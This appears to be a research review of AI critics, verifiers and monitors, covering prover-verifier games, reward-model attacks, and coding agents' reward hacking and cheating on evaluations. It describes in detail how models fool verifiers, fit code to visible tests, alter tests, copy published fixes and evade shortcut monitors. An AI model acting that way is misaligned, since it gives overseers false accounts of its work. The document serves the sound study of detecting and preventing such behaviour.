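1. A new copy of the verifier learns to score correct solutions above wrong ones. Its examples come from the starting prover and the provers of all earlier rounds, with equal numbers of right and wrong solutions.
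2. A new copy of the prover trains with PPO against this verifier, on a separate set of problems.
3. The prover's solutions join the pool of examples for the next verifier.

Only the pool of examples carries over from one round to the next. As in Adv-RM, RL trains the model that searches for failures, and the critic learns from those failures by supervised training.

The prover's reward depends first on the verifier's score. For each problem, the prover writes a batch of solutions, and the training program subtracts the batch's average score from each solution's score. A solution that scores at or below the average gets −1. For a solution above the average, the difference is added to the reward if the solution suits the prover's role and subtracted if it doesn't. Suppose the verifier gives four solutions by the sneaky prover scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, for an average of 0.5. The first gets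 +1.5 if it is wrong, and the second gets −0.5 if it is right. The other two get −1 whether they are right or wrong.

A seemingly simpler rule worked less well. It gave the same low reward to every solution that did not suit the role, and gave every other solution its score. Kirchner and colleagues think that the two roles quickly developed different styles under this rule. Since most helpful solutions were right and most sneaky ones wrong, the verifier could do well by recognising the style instead of checking the mathematics. Under the main rule, a tiny classifier could tell the roles apart almost perfectly by the end of the first round but hardly better than chance in the last. The way a searcher is rewarded therefore affects what a critic can learn from the failures the searcher finds.

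The sneaky prover's mistakes became subtler over the rounds. One early solution that fooled the verifier contains the errors 45 + 90 = 110 and 3 × 60 = 150. In a later one, two flatmates split the cost of painting 1,150 square feet. Paint is $50 a gallon, and each gallon covers 400 square feet. The solution's only mistake is to give 1,150/400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so the flatmates buy four gallons instead of three and pay $100 each instead of $75.

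The verifier became more accurate. Kirchner and colleagues gave it equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from the latest helpful prover and checked whether the one it ranked highest was correct. The share of correct choices rose over the rounds, and the equal numbers kept the prover's own rising success rate from contributing to the increase.

They also trained new sneaky provers against each finished verifier, under three different reward rules. An attack usually counted as successful once at least 95% of the prover's solutions were wrong and the verifier scored them as high as the helpful prover's correct ones. Attacks on verifiers from later rounds generally needed more training to succeed. After the first round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps against a verifier built with 1% of the prover's initial training compute. A verifier built with 0.1% remained vulnerable to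 two of the three attacks until a late round.

A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model like itself, though poorly chosen settings could also be the cause. Training became unstable with the smallest verifier, at 0.01%.

This is a fairer test than replaying old attacks, and the verifiers did better on it than the Go programs that lost to newly trained opponents. But the problems were easy, and their solutions followed standard patterns. The attackers also came from the same family of models, and each had a limited number of steps. Kirchner and colleagues describe their attacks as far from complete.

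In another experiment, the prover had no roles and trained only on the verifier's score. Each round ended when fewer than 20% of the prover's solutions were correct, and the next verifier learned from the resulting mistakes. The prover generally took longer to reach this threshold in later rounds, so retraining did delay over-optimisation. But the retrained verifiers were only sometimes better at resisting the other two types of attack. Resistance may carry over better to other attacks when a searcher looks for convincing mistakes than when they simply turn up in ordinary training.

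In the main human test, 75 contractors made 15,983 judgements, with 45 seconds for each solution. They became faster and more accurate on the helpful prover's solutions from round to round. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as those of the starting model, and it solved substantially more problems, though still fewer than the model trained only for correct answers. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid this loss of accuracy by using one model to solve the problem and a second to turn the answer into a proof that a verifier can check.

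Contractors also became less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, which suggests mistakes that fool a small verifier fool people too. This result comes from a pilot in which ten contractors saw the rounds in order over about a month, so practice or fatigue could have affected it. Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot potentially flawed.

The game needs a known correct answer for every training problem. Kirchner and colleagues hope that a verifier trained on many subjects with known answers would also work on subjects without them. They did not test this, since they used only one set of problems.

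### Newer tests and outside attackers

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) examined whether adversarial training helps with new tasks. A generator learned to write faulty reasoning that a process reward model would accept, while the reward model learned to detect it. With this reward model, a separate solver was on average 3.4 percentage points more accurate on mathematics benchmarks than with the best alternative, and the gain was 5.3 points on tasks unlike those in training. It is encouraging that the advantage did not shrink on unfamiliar tasks, but solver accuracy is an indirect measure and doesn't show how many new types of error the reward model caught.

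In *AdvSim2Real* (2026), researchers trained web agents, which carry out tasks on websites, against models that planted misleading instructions in web pages. They then tested the agents against Kimi-K3, a stronger model that had played no part in the training. Before training, the agent completed 74.9% of tasks without interference, 48.1% against the attackers used in training and 23.0% against Kimi-K3. Training raised the Kimi-K3 figure by 7.7 points, so some of the resistance carried over to an unfamiliar attacker. But every trained version's completion rate was still at least 47 points lower with Kimi-K3 interfering than without interference. These agents were not critics, so the results are only a rough guide to what a hardened reward model would face.

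It also matters whether the attacker can learn. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), one language model was told to defend a wrong answer to a difficult science question, and a smaller model with no special training had to accept or reject it. The smaller model accepted the wrong answer in 6.1% of 198 runs, and in 9.1% when the attacker was also told that the model judging it was small. Neither attacker learned from its successes, and the study explicitly does not extend these rates to attackers that adapt. The generators that reached near-perfect scores from process reward models could learn from every reward.

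The usual defense against such attackers is to update the critic together with the generator. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) says this reduces distribution shift but warns that the two models can also converge on the same errors. It recommends anchoring the critic to outside evidence of what people prefer, or maintaining strong adversarial competition.

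## Coding agents in training: when the generator outgrows its checks

In the prover–verifier game, a solution was a few lines of school mathematics, and a program could compare its final answer with a key. A coding agent may read many files and run many commands before it submits a change, and its reward usually comes from running tests. *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team's account of training such agents at Alibaba, describes how this reward went wrong and what the developers added to it.

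### How tests reward a repair

The training tasks come from projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code. In each case someone had reported an issue, and the project's maintainers had later accepted a change that resolved it. An automated pipeline turns this history into a task:

1. It splits the accepted change into the repair and the tests that came with it.
2. It restores the project to its state before the repair.
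3. It checks that the tests fail on the old code and pass once the repair is in place.
4. The agent receives the issue and the old code, and edits the code. Its reward depends on whether the tests then pass.

Step 3 confirms that the tests distinguish the old code from the official repair, but the tests may still not match the issue. One task's whole instruction was "do-while loop", but its tests also required operators it never mentioned, so a correct do-while loop alone would fail. Another task asked the agent to fix an import failure, but its tests covered only unrelated physics calculations, so an agent could pass without fixing it.

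The Qwen Team built a judge to filter out such tasks. It is itself an agent, which explores the project, runs commands and reads the tests. They compared its verdicts with human annotations. The version that did best on the harder of its two questions took a majority of three votes and had worked examples and the official repair to consult:

| Question | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Is the instruction clear? | 100% | 83% |
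| Do the tests match the instruction? | 76% | 87% |

These figures appear to measure how well the judge found good tasks, not faulty ones. If so, about a quarter of the tasks the judge approved on the second question still had mismatched tests, and the table does not show what share of the faulty tasks the judge removed. Training on the filtered tasks nevertheless improved an agent's results on two versions of SWE-bench, a family of benchmarks made from real repository issues, and left them about the same on a third version.

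### Incomplete tests and deliberate shortcuts

An agent that tries to fix the /safedir path check but overlooks /safedir_old can still pass an incomplete test suite, though one more test would catch the mistake. An agent that finds and copies the maintainers' published repair will also pass, and no extra test would catch the copying, because the copied code is correct. Rewarding copying teaches the agent to look for existing answers, which won't help with a problem that nobody has solved. To detect copying, a critic has to examine how the agent worked as well as what it produced.

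The Qwen Team automatically reviewed attempts by Qwen-Turbo, one of its models, for seven kinds of suspicious behaviour. The model passed the tests in 60.0% of its attempts.

| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Tests passed | Difference from overall rate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting the code to the visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% | −8.4 |
| Searching the project's history for the repair | 21.1% | 56.6% | −3.4 |
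| Choosing a change with the grader in mind | 8.8% | 56.4% | −3.6 |
| Altering the testing set-up | 8.3% | 41.5% | −18.5 |
| Looking up the fix outside the project | 7.0% | 61.7% | +1.7 |
| Retrieving a ready-made solution | 4.3% | 72.3% | +12.4 |
| Altering the tests or their expected answers | 3.7% | 47.3% | −12.7 |

Of the behaviours in the table, only retrieving a ready-made solution and looking up the fix outside the project were associated with higher success. Before this review, the developers had removed later changes from the projects' histories and cut off network access for tasks that did not need it. They take the negative differences in success as a sign that these precautions reduced the advantage of several shortcuts. The table alone can't establish that, because agents may alter tests mainly on tasks they are already failing, and there is no matching table from before the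 precautions. All the correlations between behaviour and success were weak, at most about 0.11 in magnitude.

### Monitoring behaviour during training

The Qwen Team then added a monitor to the RL training of another version of Qwen-Turbo. It checks the agent's commands, network use, edits and final change against a list of high-risk patterns, and a match lowers the reward. Periodically, a reviewing agent reads a sample of recent attempts, favouring those that passed the tests or triggered the monitor, and the developers add any recurring new shortcuts to the list.

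The results below are averages over three versions of SWE-bench. The last row adds the two above it.

| Share of tasks | Trained without the monitor | Trained with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Tests passed and monitor not triggered ("clean") | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Tests passed and monitor triggered | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| All tasks with tests passed | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The paper's introduction attributes this change to the task filter and the monitor together, but the experiment compares training with and without the monitor. A developer who looked only at test results would have chosen the agent trained without the monitor, because it passed more often. That agent's clean rate fell sharply late in training while its raw pass rate could remain high, much as true quality falls when a generator over-optimises a learned reward model.

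The monitor also helped define success in this experiment, because a solution counted as clean if the monitor did not flag it. A shortcut that the monitor missed would therefore raise the clean rate, and a false alarm would lower it. The Qwen Team give no precision or recall for the monitor, so it is hard to say how much of the 20-point gain came from solutions without shortcuts. The drop in the listed kinds of shortcuts is more certain, since the agent had reason to stop using exactly those.

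They also report no trial of the monitor on shortcuts that were missing from its list. The agent can earn full reward from a new shortcut until the reviewer notices a pattern and the developers update the list, so the system limits how long a shortcut earns reward but may not catch it the first time. A direct test would be to leave one known kind of shortcut off the list, train the agent, and have people examine a sample of the solutions that the monitor did not flag.

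A monitor's recall can also change with the generator. In one comparison in *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), the same monitor caught 86% of one model's shortcuts and 61% of the shortcuts taken by a group of models trained to have a particular character. On a second benchmark, most of the difference in recall came from which tasks each model had cheated on.

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, provide a more independent test of monitoring as a training penalty. Their monitor reads the internal calculations that an 8-billion-parameter model makes while it writes code. The monitor did not change during a training run, and a different model, GPT-5.4, judged which of the agent's passing solutions were shortcuts. The reward was

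R − λψ,

where R is 1 if the visible tests pass and 0 if they fail, ψ is the monitor's score between 0 and 1, and λ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the monitor is certain that a passing solution is a shortcut, so ψ = 1. With λ = 0.5 the agent still earns 0.5, more than the 0 for an honest attempt that fails and raises no suspicion. With λ = 2 it earns −1.

The results matched this arithmetic. Without a penalty, 82% to 91% of passing solutions were shortcuts. The share was still 81% with λ = 0.5, but fell to 30% with λ = 1 and to between 1% and 5% with λ at 2 or 10. At those two highest settings, honest passes rose from 5–8% of attempts to 27–32%. An accurate monitor can therefore fail because its penalty is too small. Honest solutions could still be wrong, since only 16% to 17% of attempts were honest and also passed hidden tests.

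This is good evidence that a fixed monitor can work for a while, but the conditions were narrow. The prompts urged the agent to pass by any means, which made shortcuts unusually common, and training lasted only 120 to 360 steps. Jiang and colleagues kept the test problems separate from the training problems, but did not hold out any kind of shortcut. One text-based detector in their study lost its accuracy when it was used to penalize the agent. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) found more generally that a monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicts how well it works during training.

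### Judging a web page by using it

Tests are even less adequate for web pages, because a page can load without errors and still look bad or have a button that does nothing. The Qwen Team first tried a judge that reads the source code, looks at screenshots and scores the page against a checklist of about 26 items. It ranked eight models much as people did, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.91. But when it compared individual pages, it agreed with people only 34% to 41% of the time. Ties may account for some of that disagreement, but the low agreement is still a concern for RL, which learns from the scores of individual outputs rather than each model's average.

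When judges of this static kind supplied the reward, the agent learned to write longer and longer styling and scripting code, which raised its scores. The developers therefore built a judge that operates the page:

1. A model reads the task and information about the page, and plans a full list of actions such as clicking, scrolling and filling in a form.
2. A program carries out the actions in a real browser and records what happens.
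3. A judge model scores the recording and the source code against the checklist.

An agent trained on this reward kept its code at a stable length and reached higher test scores than agents trained with either of two static judges. The interactive judge still receives the source code, so it presumably resists the exploit because it also checks whether the page works. The experiment covers only one exploit, though. An agent might learn to make a page respond only to the actions that the planner usually chooses, and the paper does not test for this.

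The developers also used the interactive judge to choose the best of four pages for supervised training. This raised a model's score in a human evaluation from 78 to 84. Its rating on an automated benchmark rose by 36 points, from 1,509 to 1,545. In a separate check, however, operating and scoring the same pages again changed a model's rating by up to 30 points. Neither result includes a static judge for comparison, so we can't tell how much operating the pages contributed to the gains.

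Their critic for whole programs, written from scratch to a specification, had different problems. It often approved code it had read but not run. Later versions sometimes repaired the generator's code before scoring it, or gave reasons to disregard a failed test. As the developers revised its instructions, the share of tasks on which it picked the best of up to four programs rose from 57.9% to 67.4%, then fell to 59.6% when they added more rules. Revising a critic can therefore make it worse, so developers need to measure each version against an outside standard, in this case the projects' original tests.

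### What visible tests leave out

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures how far passing tests can mislead. It gives coding agents 30 large programming tasks, from a parser for a simple data format to an operating system kernel. The researchers' own solutions ranged from about 1,500 to 110,000 lines. Each task has a specification and two sets of tests. The agent can see tests that check one feature at a time, while hidden tests combine the same features without adding requirements beyond the specification. For a database, the visible tests might join two tables, group rows and filter groups in separate queries, and a hidden test might do all three in one query.

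The measure is the share of visible tests passed minus the share of hidden tests passed. One database program passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones, a gap of 65 percentage points. The program handled each feature separately, and its parts could not share information when a query needed several of them.

Nearly every agent passed almost all the visible tests, but the hidden results varied widely. For Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, the average gap between visible and hidden test results was roughly 43 to 48 points, depending on how the agent searched for solutions. The gap that 90% of runs stayed below grew by about 27 points (28 in the paper's abstract) for each tenfold increase in code size. Program size explained only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

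Zhao and colleagues call this difference the reward hacking gap. The name is too strong because, as *Countdown-Code* (2026) points out, ordinary errors can also make a program pass visible tests and fail hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues themselves found on inspection that deliberate exploits were rare and that failures to combine features were far more common. When they added visible tests that combined features, the gap shrank from 35 points to 9 on the database task, but it grew by 25 points on the C compiler task and barely changed on several others. Some of the gap therefore comes from missing tests, and some from the difficulty of the work.

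The clearest exploit appeared on the C compiler task, where an agent produced a "compiler" that had only memorised the answers to the visible tests. It passed 97% of them and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search procedure kept the memorising version because its visible score was higher. This happened without any training, through selection on a faulty score alone.

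Even a genuine test suite can miss an entire type of fault, as happened with another compiler. Claude Opus 4.6 built it under continuous human supervision, and it passes a well-known collection of more than 900 test programs. On *SpecBench* it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Nearly all its failures were on invalid programs that it accepted instead of rejecting. The collection used in its development checks that valid programs run correctly, but not that invalid ones produce an error.

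### One model, three time horizons

Shortcuts can also distort measurements of a finished model. In June, METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems, tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a person. It does not measure how long the model can keep running, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains.

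METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software.

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
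| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which is why the middle interval is so wide. Counting those attempts as failures assumes the model would not have solved the tasks honestly, which may be wrong for some of them. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. The usual rule puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

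The 11.3-hour figure also depends on METR's ability to detect cheating, since any cheating attempt it missed counts as a success. METR adds that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post before publication, though METR says it did not change the post's conclusions or tone as a result.

### Does every fixed reward eventually fail?

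The Qwen Team conclude that no fixed reward can remain effective as the generator improves, so developers must keep rebuilding the critic. They argue that a good reward must be cheap enough for training, close to what the user wants, and hard to exploit, and that existing methods usually meet only two of these requirements. Tests are cheap and fairly hard to exploit but cover little of what the user wants. Model judges are cheap and cover more, but a stronger generator can exploit them. Expert reviewers follow what the user wants closely and are hard to exploit, but they are too expensive for training.

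As part of their case, they cite Rice's theorem (1953), which implies that no procedure can decide for every possible program whether it behaves as intended. The theorem applies equally to programs by weak and strong generators, so it doesn't show that a critic gets worse as the generator improves. It also doesn't rule out a critic that can judge the programs agents actually write.

The experiments give more direct support. The tests alone became a bad reward for Qwen-Turbo as training went on, and static judges of web pages rewarded length. In both cases, a critic with access to different evidence did better. But these experiments show only that particular rewards failed. They follow an agent through training and don't compare weaker and stronger agents under the same reward.

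Other evidence on stronger generators is mixed. In *SpecBench*, more capable models passed about as many visible tests as weaker ones but wrote better programs, so the gap between their visible and hidden test scores was smaller. The visible tests therefore overstated the performance of strong models less than that of weak ones, though no model closed the gap. But GPT-5.6 Sol was highly capable and had the highest cheating rate that METR had detected. Greater ability can help an agent both do the work properly and find ways around it. Which effect dominates may depend on what the agent's training rewarded, and neither study isolates that factor.

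*The Verification Horizon* lists training the critic and the generator together as a direction for future work, and supports the idea with an analogy rather than a result. It compares the proposal to generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces outputs such as images and another learns to tell them from real ones. The second network has real images to learn from, but a critic of coding agents has no equivalent supply of solutions known to be right, so it needs people, hidden tests or some other source to confirm each new kind of fault.

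The monitor comes closest to putting the proposal into practice, but the Qwen Team did not compare it with a version whose list stayed fixed, so the 20-point gain could have come mostly from the original patterns or mostly from the updates. RLAC did make such a comparison, and its adaptive critic kept finding errors better than the fixed one did. In *HACKTRACE*, however, a fixed monitor remained accurate over a short run. *The Verification Horizon* is a preprint from a single developer, which relied largely on its own models as agents and judges. Settling the question for coding agents would require training several agents of different strengths, each once with a fixed monitor and once with an updated one, and having outside reviewers decide which solutions were honest.

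## A code reviewer in daily use: what detection is worth after training

During training, a critic's false alarm slightly reduces the reward. Once developers start using the critic, false alarms waste their time, and people who receive too many stop reading its comments. OpenAI faced this problem when it added a code reviewer to Codex, its coding agent. The reviewer comments on faults it finds in pull requests, which are proposed changes that others can inspect before they join a project's main code. Trębacz and colleagues described the system in December 2025. It is the largest example in this report of a critic in everyday use, but most of the figures come from OpenAI itself.

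### What context and training added

CriticGPT judged short, self-contained programs. Most later attempts at automated review gave a model little more than the diff, the lines that a change adds or removes. This is fast, but some faults don't show in the diff. *Custom Code Review rules for Codex* (Srikanth, 2026) gives the example of renaming a field in a service's response, which looks like routine cleanup but breaks other programs that still expect the old name.

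OpenAI had experienced engineers rate comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects. GPT-5, with a standard prompt and only the diff, found many serious faults but also raised many false alarms. When the researchers gave it access to the whole repository and let it run code, it caught more critical faults with fewer false alarms. Repository access lets a reviewer find, for example, other programs that use a renamed field, and running code lets it test a suspicion before reporting it. Trębacz and colleagues report only the combined gain, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

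Dedicated training then made the comments less likely to be wrong or unimportant. This was done as part of training the Codex models, and Trębacz and colleagues do not describe the algorithm or reward. The reviewer is therefore good evidence about using a trained critic, but weak evidence about what RL in particular adds.

The ratings are also less certain than they look. In a talk about the project, Trębacz said that even experienced engineers struggled to judge comments on code they did not maintain. She had dismissed comments on her own code as wrong, and discovered only after an hour's work that Codex was right.

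### When a comment is worth making

Trębacz and colleagues want each comment to have a positive expected value, which they define as

P(correct) × benefit − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose that checking a comment takes 5 minutes and a false alarm costs another 10 in lost time and trust. If p is the chance that the comment is correct and b the minutes saved by catching the fault, the comment is worth making when

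p·b − 5 − (1 − p)·10 > 0, or p > 15/(b + 10).

| Value of catching the fault | Confidence needed |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 100% |
| 10 minutes | 75% |
| 60 minutes | 21% |
| 6,000 minutes | 0.25% |

Flagging a minor fault is therefore worthwhile only if the reviewer is nearly certain of it, and a correct remark about style may not be worth making at all. The reviewer also needs more confidence when a flag takes longer to check. If checking took an hour, as in Trębacz's anecdote, even a fault worth 60 minutes would require 100% confidence.

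The rule also leaves some real faults unreported by design. For example, a reviewer might suspect 100 faults, each with a 15% chance of being real, where catching a real one saves 60 minutes. Reporting them all would save 900 minutes but take 1,350, so the reviewer should report none of them, and about 15 faults go into the product. Unfamiliar types of fault are especially likely to fall below the threshold, because a reviewer will often be less sure of them.

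In principle the formula covers rare disasters, since a fault worth 6,000 minutes justifies a comment at 0.25% confidence. But at that level the reviewer would post about 400 comments for each real fault, and nobody would read them for long. It would also need accurate estimates of very small probabilities and very large losses. OpenAI accepted somewhat lower recall so that developers would trust the reviewer's comments, although users can instruct it to report more. GitHub made a similar choice for its Copilot reviewer. GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* says "Silence is better than noise", and Copilot makes no comment in 29% of its reviews.

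### What developers did with the comments

By October 2025, the Codex reviewer was handling more than 100,000 external pull requests a day, as well as every pull request in OpenAI's own repositories. It commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex had written entirely by itself. Authors changed the code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on human-written pull requests.

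The seven-point difference has several possible explanations. The reviewer may be worse at judging Codex's code, or people may care less about code they didn't write. If Codex makes fewer of the faults the reviewer looks for, the lower base rate alone would make a larger share of the reviewer's comments false alarms.

In *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) collected comments by coding agents in 341 Python projects on GitHub and counted how many discussions someone had marked as resolved. The share was 54.8% for Codex (2,267 comments), 67.2% for Cursor and 72.9% for Copilot. This ranking is weak evidence of which agent is most often right, because the agents comment on different things. Functional defects made up about 89% of Codex's resolved comments but only 18% of Copilot's, which were more often about documentation and style.

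An unresolved comment isn't necessarily wrong. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 unresolved discussions in which a developer had replied. In 114 of them, the developer had accepted the comment or fixed the problem. The suggestion was incorrect in only 67, and in another 112 the developer had written the code that way deliberately. A change in the code also doesn't prove that the comment caused it. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) counts a suggestion as adopted if a later change alters the same line, but warns that developers may alter it for unrelated reasons.

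These rates are at best rough measures of precision, and they don't measure recall. If a reviewer makes 20 comments and developers act on 10, the rate is 50% whether the code contained 10 serious faults or 1,000. The reviewer may have found all the faults in the first case, but found at most 2% in the second.

*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested code reviewers on 174 pull requests that had each introduced a known defect. Language models judged 78.0% of the comments by Google's commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, to be useful, but the tool found only 8.1% of the known defects. The best systems tested, built on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, found about a third.

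### The faults that nobody commented on

OpenAI measured recall only on faults it already knew about. It took faults that an earlier reviewer had flagged in OpenAI's code and people had confirmed, then checked how many of them GPT-5.1-Codex also found. The test excluded any fault the earlier reviewer had missed, so the result may overstate recall on all faults and can't show whether the two reviewers miss the same kinds of faults.

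The researchers also varied the reviewer's inference budget, the amount of computation it can use per review. Even with a small budget, the reviewer found a large share of the known faults. But recall was consistently lower on code written by Codex than on human-written code, and it fell faster as the budget shrank. Trębacz and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of code may differ in how hard they are to check. The sets of known faults may also differ, so the comparison does not prove that Codex's faults are harder to find in general. Still, the result is a reason for caution about low-budget reviews as models write more of the code.

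Past incidents are a less circular test, because something other than the reviewer revealed the fault. Datadog, a company that makes monitoring software, reconstructed pull requests that had contributed to incidents and ran Codex on them. According to OpenAI's *Datadog uses Codex for system-level code review* (2026), the engineers responsible said its feedback would have made a difference in about 22% of the incidents. Human reviewers had approved all of these changes, so 22% is a real gain, though Codex would not have helped with most of the incidents. The engineers knew what had gone wrong when they judged the comments, so a vague warning may have looked more useful than it would have been at the time.

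Anthropic's figures show a similar contrast. When Anthropic used its code reviewer internally, engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect (InfoQ, 2026). But a retrospective analysis found that an automated Claude reviewer would have caught only about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

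Yang, He and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Microsoft, ran the broadest independent test in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* They traced 1,000 bugs in open-source projects to the pull requests that introduced them. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the change was merged, and the other half were found only later. A model read each pull request without being told that it contained a bug, and the researchers checked whether any of its first five comments identified the bug.

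| Model | Bugs that people caught before merging | Bugs found only after merging |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% |

Every model did worse on bugs that human reviewers had missed, where help is most valuable. Recall on these bugs improved greatly between Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 5, which came out about five months apart. However, results were up to 25.5% lower on private code from one large company, where far fewer bugs were visible in the diff alone. All the models ran in GitHub's Copilot software, so these figures do not describe the Codex reviewer. The figures also exclude undiscovered bugs, and the study did not measure false alarms.

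Yang and colleagues' results support two of the points above. Replacing a prompt that favoured only important findings with one that encouraged more exploration raised recall by 5.8% and cost by 10%, so the model was capable of finding some of the bugs it had missed. Raising the reasoning effort of a small model, GPT-5.6 Luna, increased its recall from 36% to 57%, at 23 times the cost.

Information from outside the code can also help. Since July 2026, teams have been able to give the Codex reviewer written rules about their project, such as which field names other programs depend on. Srikanth reports that having the rules raised the share of target violations the reviewer found in OpenAI's main test from 58.3% to 98%. Short rules limited to particular files worked better than broad ones, which easily produced noise. The improvement is large, but it applies only to faults that a team knows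 about and can describe in advance.

### Why OpenAI keeps the reviewer apart from the training reward

The same reviewer could in theory supply the reward when OpenAI trains Codex to write code. Trębacz and colleagues advise against this because the two jobs need different thresholds. A training check should catch as many mistakes as possible, and nobody has to read its false alarms. If checking took no time and a false alarm did as much harm as losing one minute, a fault whose detection saved 10 minutes would justify a flag at 9% confidence instead of 75%. Training checks can also use extra information about the task, whereas a deployed reviewer often has to guess what the developer intended.

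They also warn that a generator trained too hard against the reviewer could learn to write overly cautious or stylised code, which would make review worse. Overly sensitive training checks carry some of the same risk if they regularly object to a sound way of writing code.

Codex treats writing and reviewing code as separate tasks but uses the same underlying model for both. If that model misunderstands how a library works, it may write a faulty call and then approve it for the same reason. Trębacz and colleagues also worry that the model could learn to get past its own checks. Kirchner and colleagues' prover–verifier game gives the general concern some support, because a verifier as large as its prover did not become more robust over the rounds.

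OpenAI does not measure this problem directly. It compares how often the reviewer raises useful points on Codex's code and on human code, and concludes that the reviewer is still similarly effective on both. But this comparison could miss a type of fault that both Codex and the reviewer overlook. If the reviewer stopped flagging such faults in Codex's code, it would make fewer comments, and developers might act on the same share of those that remained.

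A better indicator is how often merged code later needs a fix. Trębacz and colleagues say they have seen fewer such cases but give no figures. The total matters as well as the rate. Srikanth reports that weekly pull requests at OpenAI more than doubled between the last quarter of 2025 and July 2026, so the same rate of missed faults would now mean more than twice as many. Both accounts describe the reviewer as an addition to human judgement and tests, but Trębacz says some people have already begun to treat its approval as a sign that code is safe.

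### Predicting a failure without preventing it

A developer can ignore a bad comment, but an AI agent that receives a bad warning halfway through a task may abandon a correct plan. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in *The Intervention Paradox*.

Their critic was a language model with 0.6 billion parameters. It learned by supervised training, not RL, from 7,636 steps that agents had taken while answering questions and using tools. Each step was labeled by whether the agent eventually completed the task. On tasks held out of training, the critic had an AUROC of 0.936, which is the chance that it gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen example from a failed run than to one from a successful run. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect ranking 1. The AUROC was measured on 1,372 examples from only 21 tasks.

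The researchers then let the critic intervene while an agent worked. When the critic put the chance of failure above 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or added a warning to the agent's instructions. The system could intervene up to three times per task. The researchers tried both methods with and without a correction for overconfidence. The table gives the agent's success rate without the critic, followed by its best result among the four versions.

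| Agent | HotPotQA (questions needing several facts) | GAIA (assistant tasks with tools) | ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% → 54.7% | 18.9% → 14.5% | 5.8% → 8.6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% → 70.3% | 34.4% → 31.1% | 14.7% → 15.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% → 38.5% | 46.7% → 16.7% | 16.1% → 16.6% |

The critic improved results only on ALFWorld, where the agents nearly always failed. It had never trained on household tasks, so this is a modest success under a large distribution shift.

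Vasudev and colleagues explain the pattern with three rates. Let p be the share of tasks that the agent fails alone, r the share of those failures that an intervention turns into successes, and d the share of successes that it turns into failures. Then

change in success = p·r − (1 − p)·d,

which is positive only when p > d/(r + d). In a pilot on 50 household tasks, Qwen-3-8B failed 89% of the time, with r at about 12% and d at about 56%. The threshold was therefore 82%, and the formula predicts a gain of about 4.5 points. If the agent had failed on only 40% of tasks, the same r and d would have meant a loss of about 29 points. They recommend such a pilot before anyone switches on a critic of this kind. But Qwen-3-8B succeeded on only five or six of the 50 tasks in a typical run, so a pilot of that size gives a very rough estimate of d.

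On HotPotQA, all the damage came from interventions in the agent's first two steps, when it already had the right answer. One question was which star of the television series *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*. The agent immediately identified Laurie Metcalf, but the critic intervened and the agent began to search. The search triggered more interventions, and the agent ran out of steps without answering. With MiniMax-M2.1, the share of unanswered questions rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

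Data from Vasudev and colleagues suggest that false alarms matter more than their paper implies. They conclude that the agent's response to correction matters more than the critic's accuracy. But in one run of 100 questions, Qwen-3-8B alone answered 58 correctly, and the critic, when added, intervened at least three times on 78. Since the agent alone had missed only 42, at least 36 of those 78 were questions it could answer without help. A critic with a high AUROC ranks cases well but can still raise many false alarms at a particular threshold. Intervening equally often but at random gave 49% success, only slightly below the critic's 51% in the same comparison.

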